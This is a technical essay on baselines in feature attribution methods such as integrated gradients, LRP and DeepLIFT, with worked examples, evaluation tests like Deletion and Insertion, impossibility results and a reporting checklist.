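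For example, with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, a path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) could go once around the unit square, through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). The path goes up the right side twice, which gives x₂ an attribution of 2, and crosses the top once from right to left, which gives x₁ an attribution of −1. The other sides contribute nothing. The attributions sum to 1, as completeness requires, but x₁ has a negative attribution even though raising x₁ never lowers the output on the square.

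Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such paths by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values, no feature may get a negative attribution. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are monotone path methods, in which no feature reverses direction, and averages of them. The researchers prove this for smooth models and extend it to networks with ReLUs.

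The theorem assumes a fixed baseline. It also allows a different path for every baseline, so a method could follow a straight line from a black image and a zigzag from a white one.

The second claim fails too. As Lundstrom and colleagues report, Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that other single paths also preserve symmetry and are easy to construct. One way is to move each feature through a fraction t^(1 + c) of its total change by time t, where c is the size of that change. Symmetric features with the same start and end values move together, so they get equal attributions. But for x₁x₂ at (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros, this path gives attributions of (1, 2), whereas IG gives (1.5, 1.5).

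Lundstrom and Razaviyayn rule out such paths by adding affine scale invariance, the axiom that a feature's unit and zero point must not affect the attributions. They show that IG is the only monotone path method that satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. The argument is simple if every feature differs from its baseline value, because one can then choose units and zero points that make every baseline value 0 and every input value 1. All features then share the same starting value and the same final value, so symmetry makes them change together along the diagonal. Converting back to the original units turns the diagonal into the straight line from baseline to input.

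This also explains why axioms of this kind can't be used to choose one baseline over another. Under affine scale invariance, any baseline can be recoded as zero if the model is adjusted to match, so explaining a photograph against a white image is the same problem as explaining the recoded photograph against zeros.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give three other sets of axioms that only IG satisfies:

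- Linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. The last of these means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features, each feature's attribution is proportional to its change.
- Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity, which concerns how attributions compare when one feature's gradient is larger than another's.
- A rule for products of powers, plus a continuity condition that extends the rule to other smooth functions through polynomial approximations. For x₁²x₂ with a baseline of zeros, the rule gives two thirds of the output to x₁ and one third to x₂.

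All of these characterise IG as a method that takes a baseline as given. Sarpong and Commey include a 2025 characterisation of IG by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn in their survey but still list the baseline and the path as separate choices. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Disagreements that remain with a fixed baseline

Even when users agree on a baseline, the axioms don't always determine the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a baseline of zeros. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always the smaller feature, so IG gives (1, 0). Shapley values give (½, ½), because whichever feature switches second raises the output from 0 to 1, as with x₁x₂ earlier.

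Integrated gradients (IG) and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetry and affine scale invariance. IG gives all the credit to the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values divide it between two features that are both necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either one "somewhat subjective".

The baseline also affects whether the two methods disagree. With a baseline of (0, 2) instead of (0, 0), x₂ is not the smaller feature in any of the combinations, so both methods give (1, 0).

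IG is undefined in some cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that for max(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the gradient is undefined along the whole line between them because the two features are always tied. Moving the baseline slightly breaks the tie. A baseline of (0.01, 0) gives attributions of 0.99 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, a baseline of (0, 0.01) reverses them, and both results are consistent with the axioms.

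### Methods that use zero without saying so

Methods with no baseline setting don't necessarily avoid the problem. Gradient × input and the basic version of LRP have no such setting, but Ancona and colleagues show that both are closely related to DeepLIFT with a baseline of zeros. All three methods can run as ordinary backpropagation, each with its own factor at each nonlinearity σ, where z is the unit's input and z′ is its value at the baseline.

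| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | derivative σ′(z) | xᵢ |
| Basic LRP | σ(z) / z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

For a ReLU, σ(z)/z is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, just like the derivative. Gradient × input and basic LRP therefore agree on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. LRP and DeepLIFT agree when the baseline is all zeros, the network has no biases, and σ(0) = 0. In that case z′ and σ(z′) are zero for every hidden unit, so DeepLIFT's factor reduces to σ(z)/z.

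LRP, DeepLIFT and gradient × input give the same attributions on ReLU networks without biases. It isn't enough for the nonlinearity to pass through the origin. For a single tanh unit with an input of 2, LRP and DeepLIFT give 0.96 but gradient × input gives 0.14, because tanh is almost flat at 2.

On ReLU networks without biases, IG with a baseline of zeros equals the gradient times the input. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every activation by the same number and leaves the same units on. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to the input, so the average gradient that IG multiplies by the input is the gradient at the input.

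Users of gradient × input or LRP thus compare their input with zeros, usually without knowing it. Koenen and Wright warn that zeros may not give a neutral prediction and may lie outside the data distribution. Ancona and colleagues defend zero on the grounds that a network's output there is often close to zero, but they also call the choice arbitrary. In their experiments, they rescaled MNIST so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made zero a mid-grey between the two.

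Raw gradients have no baseline, hidden or otherwise, but they give up completeness, as the saturated network in the first section showed.

### Completeness and weak dependence on the input

Srinivas and Fleuret argue that an attribution method can't have two desirable properties at once, completeness and weak dependence on the input. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and acts as a linear model, w·x + b, within each one. Weak dependence requires all inputs in a region to get the same attributions, since the same linear model applies to them all. Raw gradients have this property because the gradient is w throughout the region.

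The worked network, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), shows the conflict. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, ½) are in the same region, with outputs of 2 and 1.5. Weak dependence requires both inputs to have the same attributions, but completeness requires the sums of their attributions to differ by 0.5 for any fixed baseline.

The gradient also lacks the information needed to recover the output. If the bias were −½ instead of −1, the gradient at (1, 1) would still be (2, 1) but the output would be 2.5. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore add a term for each bias. In a ReLU network,

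f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ,

where the second sum runs over all the biases. This works because multiplying every feature and every bias by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number too. In the worked network, the terms are the same as those LRP gave earlier, 2 and 1 for the features and −1 for the bias. The gradient and the bias terms are constant within each region, and anyone who has them can calculate the output for any input in that region.

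This resolves the conflict by weakening completeness, because it assigns part of the output to biases instead of features. The attribution still depends on zero, because the earlier shift by (−1, −1) moves the whole output to the bias, as it did with LRP.

### Deletion and Insertion

If axioms can't choose a baseline, researchers can try to measure which one produces the most faithful attributions, meaning those that best reflect what the network does. The two most popular tests are Deletion and Insertion, which Kim and colleagues combined into DiffID. In the notation of *Back to the Baseline*, slightly simplified:

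Deletion = Σᵢ f(x with the top i features replaced)

Insertion = Σᵢ f(x with all features except the top i replaced)

Both sums run from i = 1 to d, and the top i features are those with the highest attributions. Lower Deletion scores and higher Insertion scores are better.

The values that replace the features are a second baseline, called the replacement here to distinguish it from the baseline used to compute the attributions.

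In a linear model, replacing feature i with the value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly that feature's IG attribution with baseline r. The Deletion score is lowest when the test replaces the features with the largest drops first. So IG with baseline r always gets the best possible Deletion score on a linear model when the test uses r as the replacement.

Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂ and the input is (1, 5), so the output is 8. The table gives the Deletion scores for both possible rankings. In the last two rows, the test changes each replaced feature by random noise between 0 and 1, and the scores are averages.

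| Replacement | Score with x₁ first | Score with x₂ first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 3 | x₂ first |
| (0, 4) | 9 | 11 | x₁ first |
| Noise added | 19.5 | 18.5 | x₂ first |
| Noise subtracted | 12.5 | 13.5 | x₁ first |

With a baseline of zeros, IG gives (3, 5) and ranks x₂ first, which scores better in the first row and worse in the second. With a baseline of (0, 4), it gives (3, 1) and ranks x₁ first, and the results are reversed, because the test favors the baseline that matches its replacement values.

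*Back to the Baseline* proves two results of this kind for linear models. When features are replaced with zeros, gradient × input, IG and two masking methods, occlusion and RISE, are optimal. When noise between 0 and 1 is added, the paper claims that raw gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal. The noise changes the output by ½wᵢ on average, which depends on the weight but not on xᵢ.

The second proof reverses the order. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest Deletion score, as in the third row. Raw gradients rank x₁ first and would score best only if the test subtracted the noise. If the noise averaged zero, all rankings would score the same. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ with one replacement and on wᵢ alone with the other.

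### Rankings on ImageNet

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so *Back to the Baseline* also reports experiments with ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The first experiment applied Deletion to more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

The paper uses 11 replacements. Five fill the pixels with a single colour: zeros, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, the dataset's median colour, and the image's mean colour. Two use noise, two shuffle pixels, and two scramble the image's wave components.

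Insertion gave much steadier rankings in a test with all 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but the reason the paper gives for this weakens the case for Insertion. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of its score comes from images unlike the training data, while most of the Deletion score comes from more familiar images. Familiarity is measured by the distance between an image and its nearest training example in the network's internal features. Insertion may therefore favour whichever method gets the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps.

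The steadiness of Insertion rankings may also be specific to the network. On a vision transformer, a different type of image classifier, they varied more, and Deletion was as unreliable as before. That experiment covered 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations.

Blücher and colleagues had proposed the difference between the Insertion and Deletion scores, which DiffID also uses, as a more stable measure, but *Back to the Baseline* found it just as unstable as the separate scores with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods. The paper suggests that the earlier study had tested only replacements that remove little information.

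According to *Back to the Baseline*, a good replacement should remove information and keep the image similar to the training data. None of the existing replacements did both well. Those that removed more information, as measured by the fall in the network's raw outputs, also produced images less similar to the training data. Replacing the whole image didn't always remove the evidence, since the network confidently assigned a label to most of the "empty" images tested.

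Ancona and colleagues designed Sensitivity-n, a test that doesn't rely on a ranking. It sets n randomly chosen features to zero and compares the fall in output with the sum of those features' attributions. They prove that none of the methods they study can make the two match for every subset unless the model is linear. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), setting either or both features to zero lowers the output by 1, so each attribution and their sum would all have to equal 1, which is impossible.

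They measured the correlation over 100 random subsets per input and about 1,000 inputs per dataset. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, did best for small subsets, while IG and DeepLIFT did better for large ones. So the best method can depend on how many features the test removes, even if the replacement value is always zero.

### Ablation tests of baselines

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used a similar test to compare baselines. Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 images that the Inception V4 network classified correctly, ranked the pixels with each baseline, and removed the top-ranked ones by replacing them with either average values or a blurred copy of the image.

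Averaging over training images beat most other baselines in both versions, as did using uniform noise. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. The linear calculation would predict this, especially since Sturmfels and colleagues used the same amount of blur for both. They ask whether uniform noise would do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and whether training images would do better if it replaced pixels with those of another image, but they didn't run either experiment.

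Another version of the test removed a box around the centre of the heatmap instead of individual pixels, because neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a removed pixel contained. All the baselines then scored about the same, and only slightly better than random attributions. Objects in photographs tend to be near the middle, so a box centred on a random heatmap will often cover them too.

Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 samples for every method, but averages over many baselines converge more slowly than single-baseline attributions, so a different number of samples could change the results.

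### Retraining the network

One objection to all these tests is that the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels, so its output may fall because the pixels were important or because the image is unlike the training images. Hooker and colleagues propose removing the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, then training a new network on the altered training images. If accuracy falls sharply, the removed pixels contained information that the new network couldn't get from the remaining ones.

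Retraining deals with the problem of strange images by making the replacement familiar, but it tests a different network from the one the attributions were meant to explain. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a dataset with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to that feature. When that feature is removed and the model is retrained, the new model uses the second feature and performs just as well, so the accurate attribution looks worthless.

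The pattern of removed pixels can also reveal the label. If the attributions trace the strokes of a handwritten 3, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey 3, which the new network can learn to recognize. Retraining therefore measures how much label information remains in the altered data, which is useful to know but does not determine which baseline best explains the original network.

### Tasks with a planted answer

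Researchers can also build a task in which they know what the network relies on. In decoy MNIST, a version of MNIST, the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the label, at 255 · y/9 for digit y. Sturmfels and colleagues trained a network on this dataset to over 99% accuracy, then removed the patch from test images and confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while a simple edge detector highlighted the digit, which looks more convincing to a person but is the wrong explanation of the network's predictions.

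This kind of test can expose a bad baseline. For the digit 0, the patch has a brightness of 0, so IG with a black baseline gives it no attribution even if the network relies on it. For the digit 9, the patch is white, and a white baseline fails in the same way. For the digit 4, both baselines differ from the patch, and the test checks only whether the patch is marked as important, not whether its attribution has the correct value.

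Even complete knowledge of the model doesn't determine that number. We know the worked network's formula exactly, but IG gives (4/3, 2/3) with one baseline and (1, 1) with another. The only attribution the formula determines is zero for a feature that the model ignores, and IG gives that zero with every baseline. A test with a planted answer can therefore detect a method that credits unused features, or a baseline that gives a used feature no credit, but many baselines will pass it.

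A related check, used in the GANMEX experiments, replaces the network's weights with random numbers to see whether the attributions change. Sturmfels and colleagues built a dataset on which a good method would fail this check. They scattered noise across each image and made its intensity encode the label, so the attributions for an accurate network looked just like those for a random one. They note, however, that people normally run the check on unmodified data.

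### A replacement generated from the network

*Back to the Baseline* proposes to fix the tests by generating a replacement from the network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes every activation in the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. If it succeeds, the final layer receives only zeros, and its biases alone determine the output. To keep the image realistic, the method treats it as a sum of waves, holds the strength of each wave at the dataset's average, and adjusts only the waves' positions.

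The resulting images vary greatly between networks, which supports the paper's claim that an image that looks empty to people may not be empty to a network. They also removed information more efficiently than the existing replacements while staying closer to the training data. However, the optimiser isn't guaranteed to find the best image.

The paper considers filling in removed pixels with a generative model instead, but rejects this for now. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow, so the evidence the network uses will still be in the image. In another example, two very different sets of removed pixels led to nearly identical reconstructions, so both would get similar Deletion scores.

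The network-generated image avoids these problems, but it still depends on an arbitrary zero, because the constant-shift problem also occurs inside the network. Suppose a network's output is 2h + 1, where h is an activation in the second-to-last layer. A developer could replace h with k = h − 3 and rewrite the output as 2k + 7 without changing the function the network computes. But an image with h = 0 produces an output of 1, and an image with k = 0 produces an output of 7, so the searches for these images have different targets.

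A Deletion test also cannot confirm that the generated image is the right baseline. If the test uses that image as the replacement, the linear calculation shows that IG will do best with the same image as its baseline. Justifying this choice therefore requires arguing that zero activations mean "no information" in the network under study.

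## Whether attributions state facts about the model

People usually read an attribution as a statement about the model: the network relied on these pixels, or the lender's formula held these debts against the applicant. If purposes, axioms and test scores often leave several baselines standing, that reading is open to a sceptical argument:

1. How a model treats an input depends only on the model and the input.
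2. An attribution can change while the model and the input stay the same.
3. So an attribution does not describe how the model treats the input.

The worked network, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), supports the second premise, since x₁'s attribution can be anywhere from 0 to 2 depending on the baseline. The data and biases stay the same here, unlike in the shift test, so correcting the preprocessing won't remove this variation.

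The usual reply is that an attribution is a fact about the model, the input and the baseline together. Cui and Fan compare it to the speed of a car, which is defined only relative to something else. A car can be doing 100 km/h relative to the road and 0 km/h relative to the car in the next lane, and both speeds are facts. Similarly, Sarpong and Commey count baseline dependence as a failure only if researchers don't state their baseline or if they present the result as canonical. Otherwise, they call it "the correct behaviour".

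Once the baseline is fixed, an IG attribution can still be right or wrong. Everyone who runs IG on the same model and input gets the same numbers, and anyone can check their sum by running the model on the input and on the baseline.

But attributions can't always be converted between baselines the way speeds are converted between frames, which is by subtracting the relative speed of the frames. In the worked network, IG gives (4/3, 2/3) with the baseline (0, 0). The attributions for going from (0, 0) to the new baseline (½, 0) are (0, 0), because the ReLU is off all the way. Subtracting them would leave (4/3, 2/3) unchanged, yet IG with the baseline (½, 0) gives (1, 1). The total is 2 in both cases, as subtraction implies, but it is divided differently between the features.

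A reference frame is enough to determine an object's speed, but an attribution depends on the method and the encoding of the features as well as the baseline. IG and Shapley values can disagree with the same baseline, and squaring a feature changes IG even if the baseline describes the same case. People also take a speed to be relative to the road when nobody names a frame. Cui and Fan propose a black image as the equivalent default for baselines, but radiologists and loan officers don't share a default.

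Under this reply, users can no longer say "the model relied on this feature" without naming a comparison, though that is the claim people most want to make. They can still say that, compared with a particular approved applicant, the rejected applicant's debts lowered the score by 30. They can also say that the formula depends on debts, which is true or false without any baseline. Neither statement establishes how much the formula relied on debts in this case, independent of any comparison.

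Relational facts can still be useful for checking a model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses the known equations of the Lorenz-63 system to calculate reference attributions independently of the network, then compares the network's attributions with them. The network's forecasts on test data are almost perfect (R² = 0.9999), but its attributions can differ most from the reference ones where it forecasts best. The paper concludes that different families of methods answer different questions and don't approximate a single true explanation.

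### The sign of an attribution

A model with one feature is enough to show how a correct attribution can mislead. Suppose x is the dose of a drug, and the model predicts a benefit of

f(x) = x(2 − x).

The benefit rises until the dose reaches 1 and then falls. A patient takes 1.5, for a predicted benefit of 0.75.

With only one feature, completeness determines the attribution, which is f(1.5) − f(x′). A baseline of 0 gives 0.75 − 0 = +0.75, and a baseline of 1 gives 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. Both are true, because the patient is better off than with no drug and worse off than with a dose of 1.

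A doctor deciding whether to raise the dose slightly needs the slope, 2 − 2x, which is −1 at 1.5. Anyone who read +0.75 as a reason to give more would make the patient worse. The −0.25 has the same sign as the slope only by luck. A patient taking 0.5 also has a benefit of 0.75, and so gets the same attribution of −0.25 with a baseline of 1, but the slope there is +1, so a little more of the drug would help.

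Sarpong and Commey list this kind of reading among the mistakes they found in published applied papers. One example is the claim that increasing a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. Here, going from 1.5 to 2.5 changes the prediction by −2. They say that such readings need strong extra assumptions about how the data arose, but this one needs an assumption about the shape of the model, and no assumption about the data can replace it.

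### Inferences from an attribution to the model

The axioms for IG mostly state what the attribution must be, given facts about the model. For instance, if the model ignores a feature, that feature's attribution is zero. Users have to reason in the other direction, from the attribution to the model. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* draws a similar distinction. It requires a justification in the model for each feature that appears in an explanation, whereas the IG axiom specifies when a feature must appear.

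A nonzero IG attribution shows that the model depends on the feature somewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Otherwise, the derivative would be zero along the whole line, and so would its average. The dependence may be far from the input, as in the saturated network, whose output is flat at x = 2. It may also occur among very dark copies of a photograph that the network would never receive in use.

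Even this inference fails for DeepLIFT. In the earlier example, DeepLIFT's attributions are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for the equivalent network g. A third network that subtracts g from f always outputs 0, so it depends on neither feature, yet DeepLIFT gives them attributions of −0.5 and 0.5. IG gives both features zero for this network, whatever the baseline.

A nonzero attribution also doesn't show that the feature is statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that IG, SHAP, LRP and several other methods give importance to suppressor variables, which have no such association. The interference feature in the PatternAttribution example is a suppressor variable. IG's attribution to it is correct as a description of the model, but it would be wrong to tell a biologist that such a feature carries information about the disease.

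An attribution of zero does not establish that the model ignores a feature, because the feature may equal its baseline value, or its effects along the line from the baseline to the input may cancel. In the drug model, for example, a dose of 2 has an attribution of 0 with a baseline of 0, because the benefit rises to 1 and then returns to its starting value as the dose goes from 0 to 2.

Zeros can mislead across an entire dataset. Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values of each feature over many inputs and drop the features with small averages, a habit whose soundness Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, investigate. With IG, the habit is unsafe. Consider

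h(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂(3x₂ − 2),

on data in which each feature is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the derivative with respect to x₁ at position α is 3α² − 2α, which averages exactly 0 over the line. The attributions are (0, 1). On the other three possible inputs, x₁ also gets zero. Its average over the dataset is therefore zero, but without x₁ nobody could tell (1, 1) from (0, 1), and their outputs are 1 and 0.

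If integrated gradients (IG) assigns a feature zero at one input under every possible baseline, and the gradient is continuous, then the model's output does not depend on that feature. As the baseline moves away from the input along a straight line, IG averages the derivative with respect to that feature over a longer and longer segment. If the result is always zero, the derivative must be zero at every point on the line. Such lines reach every other input, so the derivative is zero everywhere.

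Agreement among a few baselines supports a claim only about those baselines. For the patient taking 1.5, baselines of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 2 give attributions of 0.75, 0.39, 0.11 and 0.75. All four are positive, but every baseline between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a negative attribution. A broader claim needs a proof. For example, if the output never falls as a feature rises, no baseline with a lower value for that feature can give it a negative attribution.

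Attributions are easiest to interpret when the baseline differs from the input in one feature, as in Sequential IG, because the attribution is then the effect of switching that feature. When several features differ, a feature's attribution no longer equals the effect of switching it alone. In the worked network, switching x₁ alone to 0 lowers the output by 2, but IG with a baseline of zeros gives x₁ only 4/3.

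### The impossibility theorem

The drug model is one example, and Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove a general result of the same kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. The result covers complete and linear attribution methods, including IG and SHAP, applied to models from a "moderately rich" class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Attributions from these methods "can provably fail to improve on random guessing" when used to infer how the model behaves.

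This can happen even with one feature. Suppose a second model, x/2, is used alongside the drug model x(2 − x). At a dose of 1.5, both predict 0.75, and with a baseline of 0, both give an attribution of +0.75. But a slightly larger dose lowers the first prediction and raises the second. Any rule based only on the prediction and the attribution must predict "raises" with the same probability p for both models. It is right about the second model with probability p and about the first with probability 1 − p, so its average accuracy over the two is 1/2, the same as random guessing.

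The same construction works with many features. Let the model be a sum of one-feature functions, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). IG then gives feature i an attribution of

fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ).

If the model is flexible enough between the input and the baseline, each function can keep its shape near the input and take any value at the baseline. Any behaviour near the input can therefore occur with any list of attributions.

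The problem arises because completeness makes the attributions depend on the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input, while the question is about the model's behaviour near the input. Averaging over many baselines doesn't help, because the attributions then depend on an average output, which can also change while the model's behaviour near the input stays the same.

The theorem covers some of the main reasons people want attributions. They want to find out how the model responds to small changes, to detect spurious features such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray, and to provide algorithmic recourse, which means telling someone what to change to get a different decision.

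This worst-case result shows that the completeness and linearity of an attribution method can't establish that a model is nearly linear. It doesn't show that trained networks usually behave like the drug model, or that attributions are useless to someone who already knows that a model is nearly linear. It also doesn't affect the inferences in the previous section, such as inferring from an input's nonzero attribution that the output depends on that input somewhere on the path.

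Sarpong and Commey instead describe the theorem as showing that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a condition resembling faithfulness, and that disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable. The claim about disagreement doesn't follow, because in a model with one feature, every complete method gives the same attribution for a given baseline, and that attribution can be uninformative about the slope.

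Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then evaluating the model repeatedly. For the patient taking 1.5, one extra run at 1.6 gives 0.64, so more of the drug lowers the predicted benefit. This method is hard to improve on when the question is so specific. It takes a lot of computation when the question covers many features and combinations of them, and someone must still choose some comparisons, such as what to put in place of a watermark when testing whether a network relies on it.

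### Assumptions that would make attributions informative

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contrasts this theorem with its own impossibility result. It says that Bilodeau and colleagues assume complex functions made of many linear pieces, whereas its result covers very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It calls its result "significantly bleaker" for that reason, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead of single features. It also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but this overlooks their advice to query the model.

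Grouping features helps with the problem of dividing credit among them. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the pair gets 1, which doesn't have to be split between x₁ and x₂. But by completeness, a group containing every feature still gets f(x) − f(x′), so the choice of baseline matters as much as before.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with all the functions the model might be and keep those that match the model's prediction at the input. From these, they keep only the functions that also have the same explanation. The explanation is informative if this last step makes the set less complex. They measure this with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

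By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because the function could change direction immediately beyond the input. They become informative if the model's slopes and curvature are low. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if the tree is shallow. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

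Günther and colleagues analyse the raw gradient and note that many of their negative results extend to anything calculated from it. IG can't be calculated from the raw gradient at the input alone, because it also needs gradients elsewhere on the line from the baseline to the input. A limit on curvature helps IG too, but how much it helps depends on the baseline. With one feature, dividing the attribution by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the average slope between the baseline and the input. If the slope changes by at most K per unit, the slope at the input differs from that average by at most K/2 times the distance to the baseline.

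In the drug model, K is 2. A baseline of 0 gives an average slope of 0.5 with a margin of 1.5, so the slope at the input could be anything from −1 to 2. A baseline of 1.4 gives an attribution of −0.09 and an average slope of −0.9 with a margin of only 0.1, so the slope must be negative, which answers the doctor's question. A nearby baseline is therefore better than one representing absence for a question about small changes, though a user who knows this much could just calculate the gradient.

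Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current methods of this kind would be appropriate under the Act unless developers supplied more information, such as a guarantee of local stability, though they acknowledge continuing debate about how to interpret such legislation. Whatever the Act requires, an auditor who receives one attribution and no information about the model's smoothness can infer very little about how the model treats similar people.

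### Medical conclusions and the baseline

In medicine, a natural comparison is with the same patient without the disease. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) calls this the perfect counterfactual baseline. It proves that IG with this baseline gives nonzero attributions only to the diseased parts of the input, because the rest of the input matches the baseline.

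Nobody has a scan of the same patient without the disease, so the paper generates approximations. It reports that attributions get gradually worse as the baseline moves from the perfect counterfactual, through two generated versions, to zeros. Someone who uses a baseline of zeros to locate a tumour could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which tissue mattered. However, the paper defines the ideal attribution as the one the perfect counterfactual gives. That standard is sensible for finding diseased tissue, but it doesn't make the perfect counterfactual the correct baseline for other questions.

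The paper also proves an upper limit on a baseline's error that falls as the baseline gets closer to the perfect counterfactual, but a closer baseline can still have a larger error. In the linear model 10x₁ + x₂, a baseline that is off by 0.2 in x₁ changes the attributions by 2, while one that is off by 1 in x₂ changes them by 1. A generated scan could be close to the ideal overall and still be wrong in the few pixels to which the network is most sensitive.

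Small differences in an otherwise sensible baseline can matter for heart recordings too. Getnet and colleagues illustrate how the baseline's offset from the recording changes the relevance of two segments. The way someone lined up the two signals could therefore direct a cardiologist to a different part of the heartbeat.

Changing the baseline doesn't always change the conclusion. In the depression study by Šarčević and Frid, the ranking of EEG channels was similar with a baseline of zeros and with the other baseline. They calculated the attributions for 4,000 recordings that the network had correctly identified as positive, so the result doesn't show whether the rankings would also be similar for the recordings it got wrong, which a hospital investigating missed diagnoses would want to understand.

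### Reporting an attribution

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey claim that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They point to five choices: how to represent absent features, which baseline to use, which path to follow, how to perturb the input, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through a network. The claim is hard to dispute for complete methods, because they divide up a difference between outputs and so need a second output to subtract.

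Their remedy is a ten-item checklist, which they offer as a proposal and not as an agreed standard.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the exact output explained |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any processing of the attributions for display |
| R3 | The baseline or distribution of baselines |
| R4 | How the method represents absent features or perturbs the input |
| R5 | The path or sampling scheme |
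| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies |
| R7 | Approximation error, number of samples and random seeds |
| R8 | Whether attributions change after randomizing the weights or labels |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known failures that may apply |

The completed example is for an image classifier, ResNet-50. The output is the logit of the predicted class, and the baseline is a copy of the photograph blurred with a radius setting of 30 pixels. IG takes 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The example includes an Insertion score of 0.74 and a warning that the images along the path may be unlike real photographs.

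Another researcher could reproduce most of this but would still have trouble interpreting it. The example doesn't give the classifier's output for the blurred photograph, so readers can't work out the total attributed to the pixels. It also omits the values that fill the missing pixels in the Insertion test, though these can affect the score. The checklist doesn't require researchers to explain why they chose the baseline or to report what happens with another one. A researcher could satisfy item R3 by writing "zeros" without specifying whether that means black, grey or an average pixel after preprocessing.

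The survey says that different baselines answer different questions, but it also says that zero is "almost always wrong" for images and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate. Whether zero is wrong depends on the question, so a report of an attribution should state the question it is meant to answer.

Suppose the worked network scores a machine's risk of failure, where x₁ is its temperature and x₂ its vibration, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An adequate report of one attribution could be short:

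The risk score is ReLU(2 × temperature + vibration − 1). It rose from 0 yesterday to 2 today, and the engineer asked why. The baseline is yesterday's reading, (0.5, 0), and today's reading is (1, 1). Integrated gradients along the straight line between them attributes 1 to temperature and 1 to vibration, which add up to the whole rise. There is no integration error because the gradient is constant along the line. With a baseline of (0, 0), the lowest possible readings, the attributions are 4/3 and 2/3, so the equal split applies only to the comparison with yesterday. Rerunning the model shows that lowering temperature by 0.1 cuts the score by 0.2, while lowering vibration by 0.1 cuts it by 0.1. The attributions do not show which reading to reduce first, and neither they nor the reruns show what is physically wrong with the machine.

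For a trained network with thousands of inputs, the report would also need the randomization check and the size of the integration error. If the software rescales the readings, the report should also give the baseline in the original units, so that an engineer can see that the comparison is with the machine's state yesterday rather than with whatever state zero represents.
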